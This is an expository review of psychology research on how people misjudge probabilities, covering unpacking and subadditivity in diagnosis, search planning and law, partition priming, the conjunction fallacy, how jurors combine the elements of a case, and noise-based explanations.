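Professional experience does not remove these effects. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the other half, the list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told all of the doctors that she had only one condition, so their probabilities should add up to 100%.

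Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three additional diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Because each doctor's answers had to total 100%, the other two diagnoses received less. Gastroenteritis, the more likely of the two, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, although the evidence about the patient was the same.

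The team also looked at treatment by describing a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and headache to 148 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. She took steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease, but her examination suggested a sinus infection. Half of the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also named four more serious conditions, such as a brain infection and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the shorter sentence, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the longer one. With about 74 students in each group, the difference is roughly nine people. This is the least secure of the four medical results, but the only one about a decision.

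*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports strong evidence of bias across six studies with lawyers, which used injury claims, a custody dispute and antitrust cases. The first three tested whether likelihood ratings of two outcomes added up to 100% and ratings of several outcomes added up to more. The next two tested whether lawyers rated an outcome as more likely when its description listed the ways it could come about. In the last study, spelling out the ways a client could win made rejection of a settlement offer more likely, and spelling out the ways the client could lose made acceptance more likely.

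Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, but Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked the same people about both the whole and its parts. He recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. All had formal training in planning searches, and on average they had worked as planners on about 26. Hill showed them a map of a forest in Nova Scotia and told them about a missing deer hunter. A line on the map marked a search area of 29 square kilometres, bounded mostly by water. Each planner estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he was outside it.

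Hill then divided the planners into two groups of 16. One group saw the search area split into five segments and estimated the probability that the hunter was in each. The other group considered five ways he could have left the area, such as following a trail across a stream. The results were as follows:

| What the group broke down | Average rating of the whole | Average total for the five parts |
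|---|---|---|
| The hunter is inside the area | 82% | 107% |
| The hunter has left the area | 19% | 72% |

For 25 of the 32 planners, the estimates for the parts added up to more than their first estimate of the whole. The decomposition gap was −25 points for the group that considered the segments and about −52 points for the group that considered the ways out. The second figure needs more caution because planners in that group saw a new map with five exits marked and heard a description of each, so some may have learned about routes they had missed. Dividing an area into segments reveals less new information, and the total of 107% is impossible whatever the planners learned.

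Hill also asked everyone to estimate the whole again at the end. Planners who had considered the ways out raised their estimate that the hunter had left from 19% to 22% on average, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The two changes differed by a statistically significant amount, but one that was small compared with the gaps. A planner could therefore give the five ways out a total of 72% and still say a few minutes later that the hunter was probably inside. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate of the possibility they had split into parts.

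The most experienced planners did no better. Of the 16 who had worked on the most searches, 8 raised their estimate after breaking it down, compared with 3 of the other 16, though this difference was not statistically significant. The gap was similar in size in both halves. Hill compares his results with 2003 research by Cahan and colleagues, in which 65% of physicians gave the possible causes of a patient's chest pain probabilities that added up to too much. Knowledge helped with fault trees, where the task was to notice missing causes, but it may help less when all the parts are already shown.

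Real search teams normally divide the search area into segments and treat everywhere else as a single category, the "rest of the world". Hill suspects that this makes them too confident that the missing person is inside the area. In his earlier work on managing searches, he identified not extending the search soon enough as the most common reason for long delays in finding people. Some planning software scales the segment estimates so that they add up correctly, but it cannot undo a shift in the planners' estimate for the whole area. Hill suggests having half of the team break down the search area and the other half break down the ways the person could have left it. He warns that a team that considered only the ways out might abandon the area too early.

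### Reminding and salience

Koehler and colleagues offer two explanations for why a more detailed description gains support. It may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or it may draw attention to possibilities they already had in mind. Psychologists call the second effect salience.

The actress case fits either explanation. Doctors might not have thought of a kidney infection until they saw it on the list, or they might have thought of it briefly and given it more weight once it was listed separately. The heart attack case is more informative because the four outcomes divide up the time the patient has left, and no doctor could forget that people who leave hospital may live for more than ten years. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute that result to attention. The same reasoning applies to Hill's segments, since a planner looking at the map could not forget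 that the search area had a northern half.

Both explanations assume that people do not work out the probability of a broad category by adding up its parts. Koehler and colleagues suggest that they form a single overall impression of it instead. The ratings of college courses hint at how they do this. Participants also rated how closely each course was related to "the social sciences as a whole". French literature scored 3.36, close to the 3.50 it scored for sociology, its best match, and well above its average of 2.80 for the four majors. People may have judged the whole category by the major that fitted best. Physics showed the same pattern, but the overall score for statistics was close to its average.

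This would help explain why packed descriptions get too little support. If one typical case represents the whole category, the other cases add little to the category's support. Redelmeier and colleagues compare the effect to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed. Random noise in people's estimates may also account for part of the excess.

Tversky and Koehler found that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities reduces the effect. It does not remove it, since the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment were counting cases out of 100 and still left many out.

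### Could naming a case simply hint that it is likely?

People might have a sensible reason to give a higher probability to whatever a question mentions. A physician asked whether a patient will die within a year may assume that nobody would ask unless death were a real possibility. If she raised her estimate for that reason, the experimenter would have changed her evidence as well as the wording.

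Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such clues may contribute, but give several reasons why they cannot be the full explanation. A question about survival and a question about death should each work as a clue, so the two ratings should have added up to more than 100%, but they added up to 99%. The physicians who rated the heart attack patient also knew that their colleagues were rating other outcomes, so they had little reason to read anything into their own question.

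Tversky and Koehler removed the clue by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly that many children. Everyone could see that the number was random and had nothing to do with families, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

These answers work best for experiments in which people rate each possibility separately. Experiments that show people a list are harder to defend against the objection, because someone has chosen what to put on the list. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three reasons why people put too few cases under "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may find the fault tree credible and assume that it already shows the important causes.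 The last would be a reasonable inference from a diagram that looks like an expert's work.

The same goes for the medical student who reads that a journalist's headache could be caused by bleeding around the brain. She may order a scan because the sentence made that possibility more vivid, or because she assumes whoever wrote it had a reason to mention bleeding. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell students that a computer had drawn the diagnoses at random from a list of possible ones, much as the telephone digits were.

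## When does breaking a claim apart make it seem less likely?

Naming some of the ways an event could happen can also make people rate it as less likely. Psychologists have seen this when the named cases are unusual, and when each case comes with its own small probability. They have also found that people's ratings of two opposite statements sometimes add up to less than 100%. As in the fault tree and diagnosis studies, the people in these experiments were not judging debates.

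### Unusual examples

In a 1999 experiment, students rated "death from a natural cause" as more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The two descriptions cover the same deaths. According to support theory, which bases probabilities on how strong the evidence for a description seems, listing causes should raise the rating or leave it unchanged.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, followed up this result with 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One of their scenarios describes Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. For others, the question named tarantulas, a typical pet to hate, or horses, an atypical one. Two more groups spent a minute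 memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses", then answered the general question. The averages over seven scenarios of this kind were:

| Version of the question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| General ("some types of pets") | 56% |
| Typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") | 57% |
| Atypical example ("horses or some other types of pets") | 45% |
| General, after memorising the typical example | 55% |
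| General, after memorising the atypical example | 55% |

Having horses in mind made no difference unless the question mentioned them. Every version also stated the alternative, that Sarah loves all pets, so students had little reason to think the question was only about animals like horses. But seven scenarios are too few to show how widely the effect applies.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, with typical examples leaving ratings unchanged and atypical ones lowering them. Rottenstreich had helped develop support theory, which could not explain these results in its existing form.

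One explanation is that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone asked about natural deaths thinks of typical causes, such as heart disease and cancer. If the question lists asthma and the flu, she thinks mainly of those instead, and adding "some other natural cause" does little to remind her of the typical ones. Suppose heart disease and cancer each have a support of 4, while asthma and the flu each have a support of 1. Total support would rise from 8 to 10 if she added the listed causes to the ones she already had in mind, but fall to 2 if she thought only of the listed causes.

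An atypical example should therefore raise the rating if the evidence for it seems stronger than the evidence for the cases it replaces. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports that Sloman and colleagues confirmed this too.

People may instead average the support for the cases they consider. In the example above, adding asthma and the flu would then lower the average from 4 to 2.5. The 2001 paper suggests that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about frequencies. It cites an experiment in which people read about an outspoken, socially conscious single woman. "Journalist" got more support than "journalist or a realtor", although the second description includes the first. This reversal did not appear when people judged how likely a randomly selected American was to have these jobs.

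Both explanations are compatible with the increases found in other experiments. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked people how likely a trial was to end without a guilty verdict. People gave a higher rating when the question mentioned "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", perhaps because it reminded them of hung juries. That list also covered every alternative to a guilty verdict, so it left out no important case for people to overlook. But Rottenstreich and Tversky found an increase in only two of the three cases where they predicted one.

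### Similar and varied examples

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai also tested whether the similarity of the listed examples affects likelihood ratings. One question asked how likely a person was to go on vacation to "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country". Another version gave a more varied list: Portugal, Ireland and Austria. Across 12 such questions, the varied lists got ratings about six percentage points higher than the similar lists in a pilot study and five points higher in a larger one. The pilot also included versions without examples, and their average rating fell between those for the two kinds of list.

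The researchers suspected that similar examples made people think of a smaller category, such as German-speaking countries. A separate test found signs of this for 3 of the 12 categories, but the effect was comparable for the other nine. They also asked 494 people to rate one event and then name as many further examples as they could. People who had seen varied lists named examples from slightly more subcategories (3.0 on average, against 2.8), but this did not explain their higher ratings.

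In the last experiment, a person owned every ticket numbered above 50 in a lottery with 100 tickets. One group rated the person's chance of winning with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any other ticket they owned. A second group got the same question with tickets 57, 74 and 89 named instead. The correct answer was 50% in both cases, but the average rating was 3.7 on a six-point scale for the similar numbers and 4.0 for the varied ones. The effect is small, and the experiments did not identify its cause, but it shows that two lists of the same length can produce different ratings even when everyone can work out the right answer.

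### Opposite statements that add up to less than 100%

Support theory predicts that ratings of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%. This held for the medical students who rated a patient's chances of surviving and dying. But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found that the total could fall below 100% for pairs of statements about obscure facts.

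Suppose someone is asked about two towns of different sizes that she has never heard of. She finds no reason to think the first is larger, so she puts the chance at 40%. She does the same for the second. Her answers add up to only 80%, although one of the towns must be larger. Macchi and colleagues attribute both subadditivity and its opposite, superadditivity, partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence.

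Psychologists have since extended support theory to allow for this. The original formula gives a statement the same probability whether the question is about it or its opposite. The extension lets people treat the statement in the question differently from its alternative. A simplified formula, which is not the published one, shows the idea:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + k × s(A)]

If both statements have equal support and k is 1, each gets 50%. If k is 1.5, the alternative counts for more, so each statement gets 40% when it is the one being judged, and the total is 80%. If k is 0.8, each gets about 56% and the total is 111%. In experiments where some totals were above 100% and others below, the published version predicted people's probabilities from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original formula did.

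### Showing the probability of each path

In the studies described so far, participants estimated the probabilities themselves. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines 13 experiments in which Karmarkar and Kupor gave participants the probabilities. In one, participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that a single kind of flea accounted for the full 58%. The other read a list of seven kinds, with chances such as 8% and 10%. Both groups then rated the total chance of infection on a slider without numbers. The group that saw the list gave lower ratings, and the other experiments produced similar results.

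Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that breaking a claim apart can make it seem less likely because small probabilities prompt people to think about how unlikely the outcome is. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that most people who saw several probabilities gave ratings near the correct total. In most of the experiments, much of the difference came from a minority who gave very low ratings.

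Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven chances instead of adding them, which gives about 8%. Among people who mentioned the 58% figure in their explanation, the list made no detectable difference. People might have invented these explanations afterwards, so the team also tried to prevent the mistake. With a pie chart, the effect was about a third as large as in a comparable experiment without one. The effect disappeared after a practice problem about adding up the shares of people who own different makes of car.

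The same aids worked less well in other scenarios. One listed 21 ways in which a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system. Their chances added up to 96%, but the total was not shown. A pie chart reduced the effect, but most of it remained. In another scenario, two kinds of pollen had a 46% and a 40% chance of causing an inflammation, and practice cut the effect only by about half. Neither chance is especially small, so averaging seems a more natural explanation here than thoughts about unlikely outcomes. Misreading the task therefore explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

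A person who accepts the seven chances but rates the infection below 58% has a negative decomposition gap because the list lowers their rating of the whole. The search planners also had negative gaps, but mainly because they gave the parts high ratings.

### Equal shares for each category

People who know little about a question tend to divide the probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that the question's wording can change how many possibilities people consider. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, so an equal share is 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day, so an equal share is 1/7.

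Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people with relevant knowledge also start by giving each category an equal share, then adjust too little. This pull towards equal shares is called partition dependence, and it can raise or lower an event's rating. Suppose someone's knowledge justifies a 10% chance of an outage, but her answer is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on that figure and 20% on the equal share. If the categories are "outage" and "no outage", she gives an outage (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 10), or 18%. If the form lists four kinds of outage and one "no outage" category, the equal shares for outages add up to 80%, and her total for them rises to 24%. If it instead splits "no outage" into four categories, an outage's equal share is 20% and her answer falls to 12%.

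The hospital doctors gave gastroenteritis close to an equal share of the total, which would be 33% on the short list of three options and 17% on the long list of six. Equal division can't fully explain their ratings, because they gave "none of the above" half of the total on the short list.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned each person to one type of wording. The average ratings were:

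| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a women's lacrosse title | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs offered to 100 people | 60% | 48% | 10% |

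The weekday question confirms that suggesting more possibilities can raise a rating when most of them count, as five of the seven days do here. The evidence was clear for this question, the Sunday question and the job applicant. It was weaker for lacrosse, where only one of the two main tests showed a difference, and absent for IBM. Wording also made no detectable difference to whether people preferred a guaranteed $10 to a bet on IBM's shares that paid $50. In the original study, 23% took a similar bet under one wording and 11% under the other.

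Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies found an effect. But the first three questions in the table formed a single study, and they decided only after seeing the data that two out of three would count as success. If they had required all three, the result would have been "mixed" by their own criteria. Most effects were also weaker than in the original, and only the job applicant effect was similar in size.

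Everyone also estimated the probability that each event would not happen. The two estimates generally added up to about 100%, except on the IBM question under the second wording, where they averaged 18% and 76%, a total of 94%. This shortfall resembles the one that Macchi and colleagues found, though Ding and Feldman could not say what made that question different.

### Which direction to expect

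Separate ratings of several mutually exclusive parts usually add up to too much. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that the excess grows with the number of parts. But for pairs of obscure statements, the total may fall below 100%.

When people give one rating to the whole event, the expected direction depends on what the question shows them:

| What the question shows | Expected change in the rating |
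|---|---|
| Strong cases that people would have overlooked | Up |
| Typical cases that people would have thought of anyway | Little or none |
| Atypical cases with weak support, plus "or some other" | Down |
| A stated probability for each path | Down, especially if people don't add the figures |
| More categories for the event than for its alternatives | Up |
| More categories for the alternatives than for the event | Down |

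The two ways of asking could give opposite results for the same list. Someone might rate "asthma, the flu or some other natural cause" as less likely than "a natural cause", yet give the three parts separate ratings that add up to more than either of those ratings. The 2001 experiment with Sarah's pets collected only single ratings, so it cannot show whether this happens.

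## How do people judge a claim that is true only if every part is true?

When a claim is true only if every part is true, people usually rate it as more likely than their ratings of the parts imply. The decomposition gap is therefore usually positive, whereas it was negative when people rated the separate ways an event could happen. This evidence comes from people who ranked statements, chose bets or acted as jurors, not from debates.

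Psychologists have found two versions of the error. In the conjunction fallacy, someone rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone or B alone. In the milder version, they rate the whole as less likely than each part but more likely than the chain rule allows. The judge with a 21-point gap on her five-item checklist made only the milder error, because she gave the whole 80% and each item 90%. Anyone who commits the conjunction fallacy also has a positive gap, but an experiment that counts only conjunction fallacies will miss people like her.

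### The Linda problem

In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked how likely she was to be a bank teller, and how likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

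In the indirect version, some people ranked a list of statements that included "bank teller", and others ranked a list that included the conjunction. In the direct version, the same people ranked both. The average ranks were almost the same in the two versions, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both statements to notice the overlap. In the direct version, 89% of students with no background in statistics ranked the conjunction above "bank teller", as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

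The researchers then tried to make the overlap obvious:

| Version of the question | Share who put the conjunction first |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Rate both, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale (graduate students with statistics training) | 36% |

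Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, but she does resemble a feminist, so adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts.

Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors in the Boston area to rank the symptoms of various patients by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

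A plausible cause, like a resemblance, can make people judge two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group put the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. The other group put the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension at 0.47%. The invasion made the suspension easier to explain, but it was also a second event that had to happen.

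People are less likely to judge a combination more common than one of its parts when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In one experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fell into each category, the share dropped to 25%. It dropped to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55 before they estimated the combination.

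Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

### Bets on a series of draws

The milder error also appears in simple gambles, where the right answer is indisputable. In one choice from Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, people could bet on a single draw with a 50% chance of success or on seven draws in a row, each with a 90% chance. They preferred the seven draws, although all seven had to succeed and the chance of that was 0.9^7, or about 48%. Since the two bets were almost equally good, the preference shows the direction of the error but not its size.

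Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a whole series are biased towards the probability of a single step. The same bias makes them underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen.

The draws in these bets were independent, unlike the items on most checklists. But Tversky and Kahneman describe earlier studies in which people rated "A and B" higher than the product of their ratings for B and for A given B. That product already accounts for any dependence between A and B, so dependence cannot explain the excess.

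### Averaging instead of multiplying

People would make both errors if they averaged the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people take a weighted average. If A is the less likely of two parts, the formula is

P(A and B) = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B)

where w is at least 0.5, so the less likely part counts for more. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, set w at 0.8, a value that had fitted people's answers well in other research. For independent parts, the two rules compare as follows:

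| Probabilities of the parts | Product rule | Weighted average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| 80% and 50% | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
| 90% and 20% | 18% | 34% | 16 points |

In the first row, the weighted average equals the probability of each part, so it is too high but is not a conjunction fallacy. In the other rows, it is higher than the probability of the less likely part, so it is also a conjunction fallacy. Averaging also doesn't account for the number of parts. Ten independent parts at 90% have the same average as five, but the probability that all ten are true is 35%.

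To test the formula, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny had 29 students in Basel watch samples of marbles from five boxes to learn what share of each box was striped. The students then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs of draws from two boxes. On average, they overestimated the single draws by 3 to 4 percentage points and the pairs by 17 to 18. About half of their estimates for pairs were conjunction fallacies. Seeing more samples helped the students rank the pairs more accurately but did not reduce their overestimation. Among students who gave similar answers when a question was repeated, the weighted average predicted the estimates of 14 out of 19 better than the product rule did in the first half of the experiment, and 13 out of 21 in the second half.

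In a second experiment, 20 students could see their own estimates for the individual boxes while they judged the pairs, and 21 could not. Those who could see them overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for the others. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates committed the fallacy on fewer than 10% of the questions, but 6 committed it on more than 90%.

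People seem to build their answers from the parts in other settings too. In *Naive Probability* (2015), participants estimated the chances of real possibilities, and their estimates broke the probability rules for conjunctions. They answered questions about compound claims faster if they had already estimated the parts.

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities*, used a task that closely resembles a checklist. Twenty students in Uppsala considered a whisky production line with four independent steps. Ten saw the chance of an error at each step and estimated the chance of at least one error in the final product. The other ten saw the chance of success at each step and estimated the chance of an error-free product.

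Suppose the steps have error chances of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%. The chance of at least one error is then 7.8%, and the chance of none is 92.2%. Averaging gives 2% and 98%. At first, most students guessed too low for "at least one error" and too high for "no error", as averaging does. After 60 practice questions with the correct answers, both groups were quite accurate, but few students seem to have learned to multiply. Many used shortcuts such as adding the error chances, which gives 8% here and works well when the risks are small.

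Averaging can be a reasonable shortcut when people know the probabilities of the parts only roughly. Sundh and Denrell point out in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that weighted averages can then correlate better with the true probabilities than products do. Someone who averages may therefore be good at telling which of two such claims is more likely to be true, while rating both too high.

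### What averaging leaves out

Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found strong signs of averaging for claims that need only one part to be true. For pairs of events, such as a Syria-Israel peace treaty and a television show's success, 174 students ranked the likelihood of each event and of the claim that one or the other would happen. More than 80% of the time, students ranked "A or B" below at least one of the two events. It usually came between them, as an average would.

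Carlson and Yates propose a different rule for "A and B", in which people give likely events a positive score and unlikely events a negative one, then add the scores. If A scores +3 and B scores −2, "A and B" scores +1, so it seems more likely than B. If both events are likely, with scores of +3 and +2, the conjunction scores +5 and seems more likely than either event. Averaging could not produce this second result, because an average is never higher than both of its parts.

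People sometimes judge a conjunction to be more likely than either of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Nearly half thought he was more likely to run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under 4:00 than to do either one.

People's judgments also depend on whether the parts are connected, which simple averaging cannot explain. In one version of the heart attack question, 58% of students thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The probabilities of the parts were the same, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

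Juslin and colleagues cite experiments in which the conjunction fallacy was just as common when people could not rely on resemblance. Resemblance and causal stories therefore seem to add to an error that people would often make anyway when combining probabilities. Random variation in their answers may also contribute.

### Could people have understood the question differently?

Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They might also take "probable" to mean "plausible", or think that "bank tellers and feminists" includes everyone who is either. On any of these readings, judging "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" might not be an error.

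Tversky and Kahneman tested several of these possibilities. The "whether or not" wording rules out the first reading, yet 57% of students still rated the conjunction higher. The researchers also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed each symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

Another experiment avoided the words "and" and "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. The extra green made the longer sequence look more typical of the die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

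After reading arguments for both sequences, 76% of another group accepted the correct argument. In the Linda problem, only 35% found the correct argument more convincing. An explanation can help, but it helps less when the wrong answer fits a vivid description of a person.

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman worked together to test their dispute over "and". Hertwig argued that the conjunction effect disappears when people estimate how many of 100 people fit a description, as long as the wording is clear. Kahneman disagreed. For *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they agreed on the tests in advance, and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. Hertwig expected the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the ambiguity and therefore the effect.

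Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the test with 1,032 people and registered their plan in advance. In both projects, the researchers compared average estimates of how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description:

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
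|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Second, 2001 | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Third, 2001 | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Replication, 2021 | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The second experiment supported Hertwig, and the other two supported Kahneman. In the much larger replication, participants assigned about twice as many people to the conjunction as to "bank tellers" with either wording, so ambiguity about "and" does not explain the effect for Linda.

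But the replication found no conjunction fallacy for a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18 out of 100 people like him were Republicans, and that 15 or 16 were both Republicans and artists. The original experiments had given mixed results for James. The fallacy therefore depends heavily on the case, and Linda is an unusually strong case.

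People may still have made the milder error for James. A separate group estimated that 36 out of 100 people like him were artists. If being an artist were unrelated to being a Republican, about 7 out of 100 would be both, which is less than half of what people estimated. The comparison is rough, because different people answered each question and artists may be more or less likely than others to be Republicans. But it shows how ratings can stay within the limit set by each part and still be much too high.

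### How jurors combine the elements of a case

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The claim is true only if all its elements are true, for example that a seller knowingly made a false statement and that the buyer lost money by relying on it. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, both meet the standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem.

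Scholars disagree about whether the conjunction problem is a real problem. In *The Conjunction Problem*, Schwartz and Sober argue that most jury instructions make proof of every element necessary for the plaintiff to win, but not sufficient, so jurors can accept each element and still reject the claim. They also point out that elements are often connected, in which case simply multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer. Other scholars think jurors should, and already do, compare the two sides' explanations as a whole. The law does not tell jurors whether to multiply, and *Conjunction and Aggregation* connects this to the way a jury pools its members' views.

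This debate is mostly about what jurors should do. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, found only two earlier experiments on what they actually do. In one, from 1978, Norwegian law students read about a cigarette lighter in a stolen car. They estimated the probability that it belonged to the defendant, that he had left it there, and that both were true. In this and similar cases, they generally gave the combination a higher probability than the experimenter calculated from their estimates for the parts.

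Irvine then ran four studies online. In the first, 766 people read about a man who had bought a house with a hidden plumbing problem and accused the seller of fraud. Some had to consider four elements, and others only two of those four. The evidence was strong in some versions and weak in others.

People gave the buyer's case an average of 82% when the evidence was strong and 53% when it was weak. But the number of elements made no difference, although extra requirements should normally make a claim less likely. The averages were 66% for two elements and 68% for four.

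Only 41 of the 766 people in this study were in the situation that worries legal scholars, where someone rates every element above 50% but the product of the ratings is 50% or lower. Thirty-three of them decided in the buyer's favour. Irvine's second study varied the legal instructions and found no clear effect on verdicts, but with 93 participants it could have missed a small one.

The third study gave people the probabilities, which makes it a better test of how they combine them. Irvine told 251 people that the two elements were independent and explained what this meant. Each person then judged 12 cases with different probabilities. For elements at 60% and 70%, for example, multiplying gives 42% and averaging gives 65%. Irvine sorted people by the rule that best matched their answers:

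| Closest rule | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Averaging the two probabilities | 139 |
| Multiplying them | 21 |
| Using mainly one of them, such as the lower | 46 |
| No clear rule | 45 |

A short introduction to probability helped a little. Of the 130 people who read it before judging the cases, 16 multiplied the probabilities, compared with 5 of the 121 who read it afterwards.

In four of the cases, the probability of each element was above 50%, but the product of the two was below 50%. More than two-thirds of the participants decided for the buyer in all four. These verdicts are weaker evidence of an error than the probability ratings, because someone could reasonably read the instructions as saying that the buyer should win if he proves each element. The participants also worked alone from short summaries, whereas real jurors hear all the evidence and discuss it.

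In the last study, Irvine described the strength of each element in words such as "likely" and "somewhat unlikely". One group of 124 people had to turn each description into a number before rating the whole case. They followed a single rule more consistently than people who did not have to do this, but it was usually the wrong rule. Averaging best matched the ratings of 75 of them, and multiplying best matched those of only 6.

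## Is the gap a systematic bias or random noise?

If judges' errors were random, researchers could shrink the gap by averaging the ratings of more judges. Suppose a single rating typically misses the right answer by 20 points and is too high as often as it is too low. The average of 25 independent ratings typically misses by 4 points. But if every judge overrates a checklist by 20 points for the same reason, the average of a thousand judges' ratings will also be 20 points too high. UK AISI's distinction between random and systematic human errors is based on this difference.

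Random mistakes can also shift the average. A judge who misremembers some past cases tends to rate likely claims too low and unlikely claims too high, which alone can produce a decomposition gap. The evidence comes from people who rated the likelihood of weather, medical outcomes and restaurant orders, not from debates.

### How misremembered cases pull ratings towards 50%

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes a model in which people judge how likely an event is by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened, but misread each case with a small probability d. Suppose a judge remembers 100 software changes, of which 90 passed a certain check, and d is 0.1. On average, she reads 81 of the 90 passes correctly and mistakes one of the ten failures for a pass. She counts 82 passes, so she puts the chance of passing at 82% instead of 90%.

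If p is the rating she would give without noise, her average rating is

average rating = (1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

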